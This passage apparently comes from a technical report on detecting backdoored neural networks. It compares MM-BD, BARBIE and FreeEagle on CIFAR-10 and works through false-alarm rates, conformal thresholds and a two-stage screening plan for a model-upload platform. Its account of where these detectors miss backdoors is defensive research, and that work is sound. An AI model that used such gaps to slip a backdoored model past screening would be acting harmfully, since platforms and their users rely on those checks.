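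A defender who has clean networks for the task can set MM-BD's threshold with a conformal method instead of assuming a Gamma distribution. Wang and Xiang's group mention this method but do not use it. The defender runs MM-BD on 19 clean networks and flags the suspect only if its p-value is lower than all of theirs. A clean suspect trained in the same way has a 1 in 20 chance of having the lowest p-value, so the FPR is 5%. An FPR of 1% requires 99 clean networks. The same method works for any detector that gives each network a single score.

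### What an alarm is worth when backdoors are rare

Suppose a platform receives 10,000 models, of which 100 (1%) have a backdoor. The next table shows what different detection rates would mean. The first row is close to BARBIE's average on CIFAR-10 with its own reference models.

| Rates from | TPR | FPR | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARBIE, clean references for the same task | 95% | 4% | 95 | 396 | 19% |
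| FreeEagle, single threshold | 65% | 4% | 65 | 396 | 14% |
| BARBIE, references from another task | 79% | 5.7% | 79 | 564 | 12% |
| MM-BD on CIFAR-10 | 90% | 13.3% | 90 | 1,317 | 6% |

Even in the best case, four alarms in five are false. The FPR matters more here than the TPR because clean models outnumber backdoored ones 99 to 1. If FreeEagle kept its TPR of 65% but had an FPR of 1%, 40% of its alarms would be true, about twice the share in the first row. Showing that a detector's FPR is below 1% requires testing about 300 clean models without a false alarm, which is more than any of the three papers used for one dataset.

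The platform therefore can't reject a model, let alone accuse its uploader, because of one alarm, but it can use the detector as a first filter. At the rates in the first row, the detector would flag 491 models for closer examination, including 95 of the 100 backdoored ones. A random selection of 491 would include about five. Five backdoored models would remain among the 9,509 that weren't flagged, so passing the filter doesn't prove that a model is clean.

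A second detector could do part of the closer examination. Suppose the platform runs MM-BD on every model and BARBIE only on those MM-BD flags. If their errors were independent, both would flag about 86 backdoored models and 53 clean ones, so 62% of the remaining alarms would be correct. In practice the gain is likely to be smaller, since unusual training can cause both detectors to flag a clean network.

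This order also saves time: the two steps would take about six days on one graphics card, compared with 20 days for running BARBIE on every model. These estimates use the speeds measured on CIFAR-10 networks, 27 seconds per model for MM-BD and 177 for BARBIE. But the platform can use BARBIE for the second step only on tasks for which it has clean reference models. For other tasks, it would need clean pictures from the uploader or elsewhere to check about 1,400 alarms, of which 90 are true.
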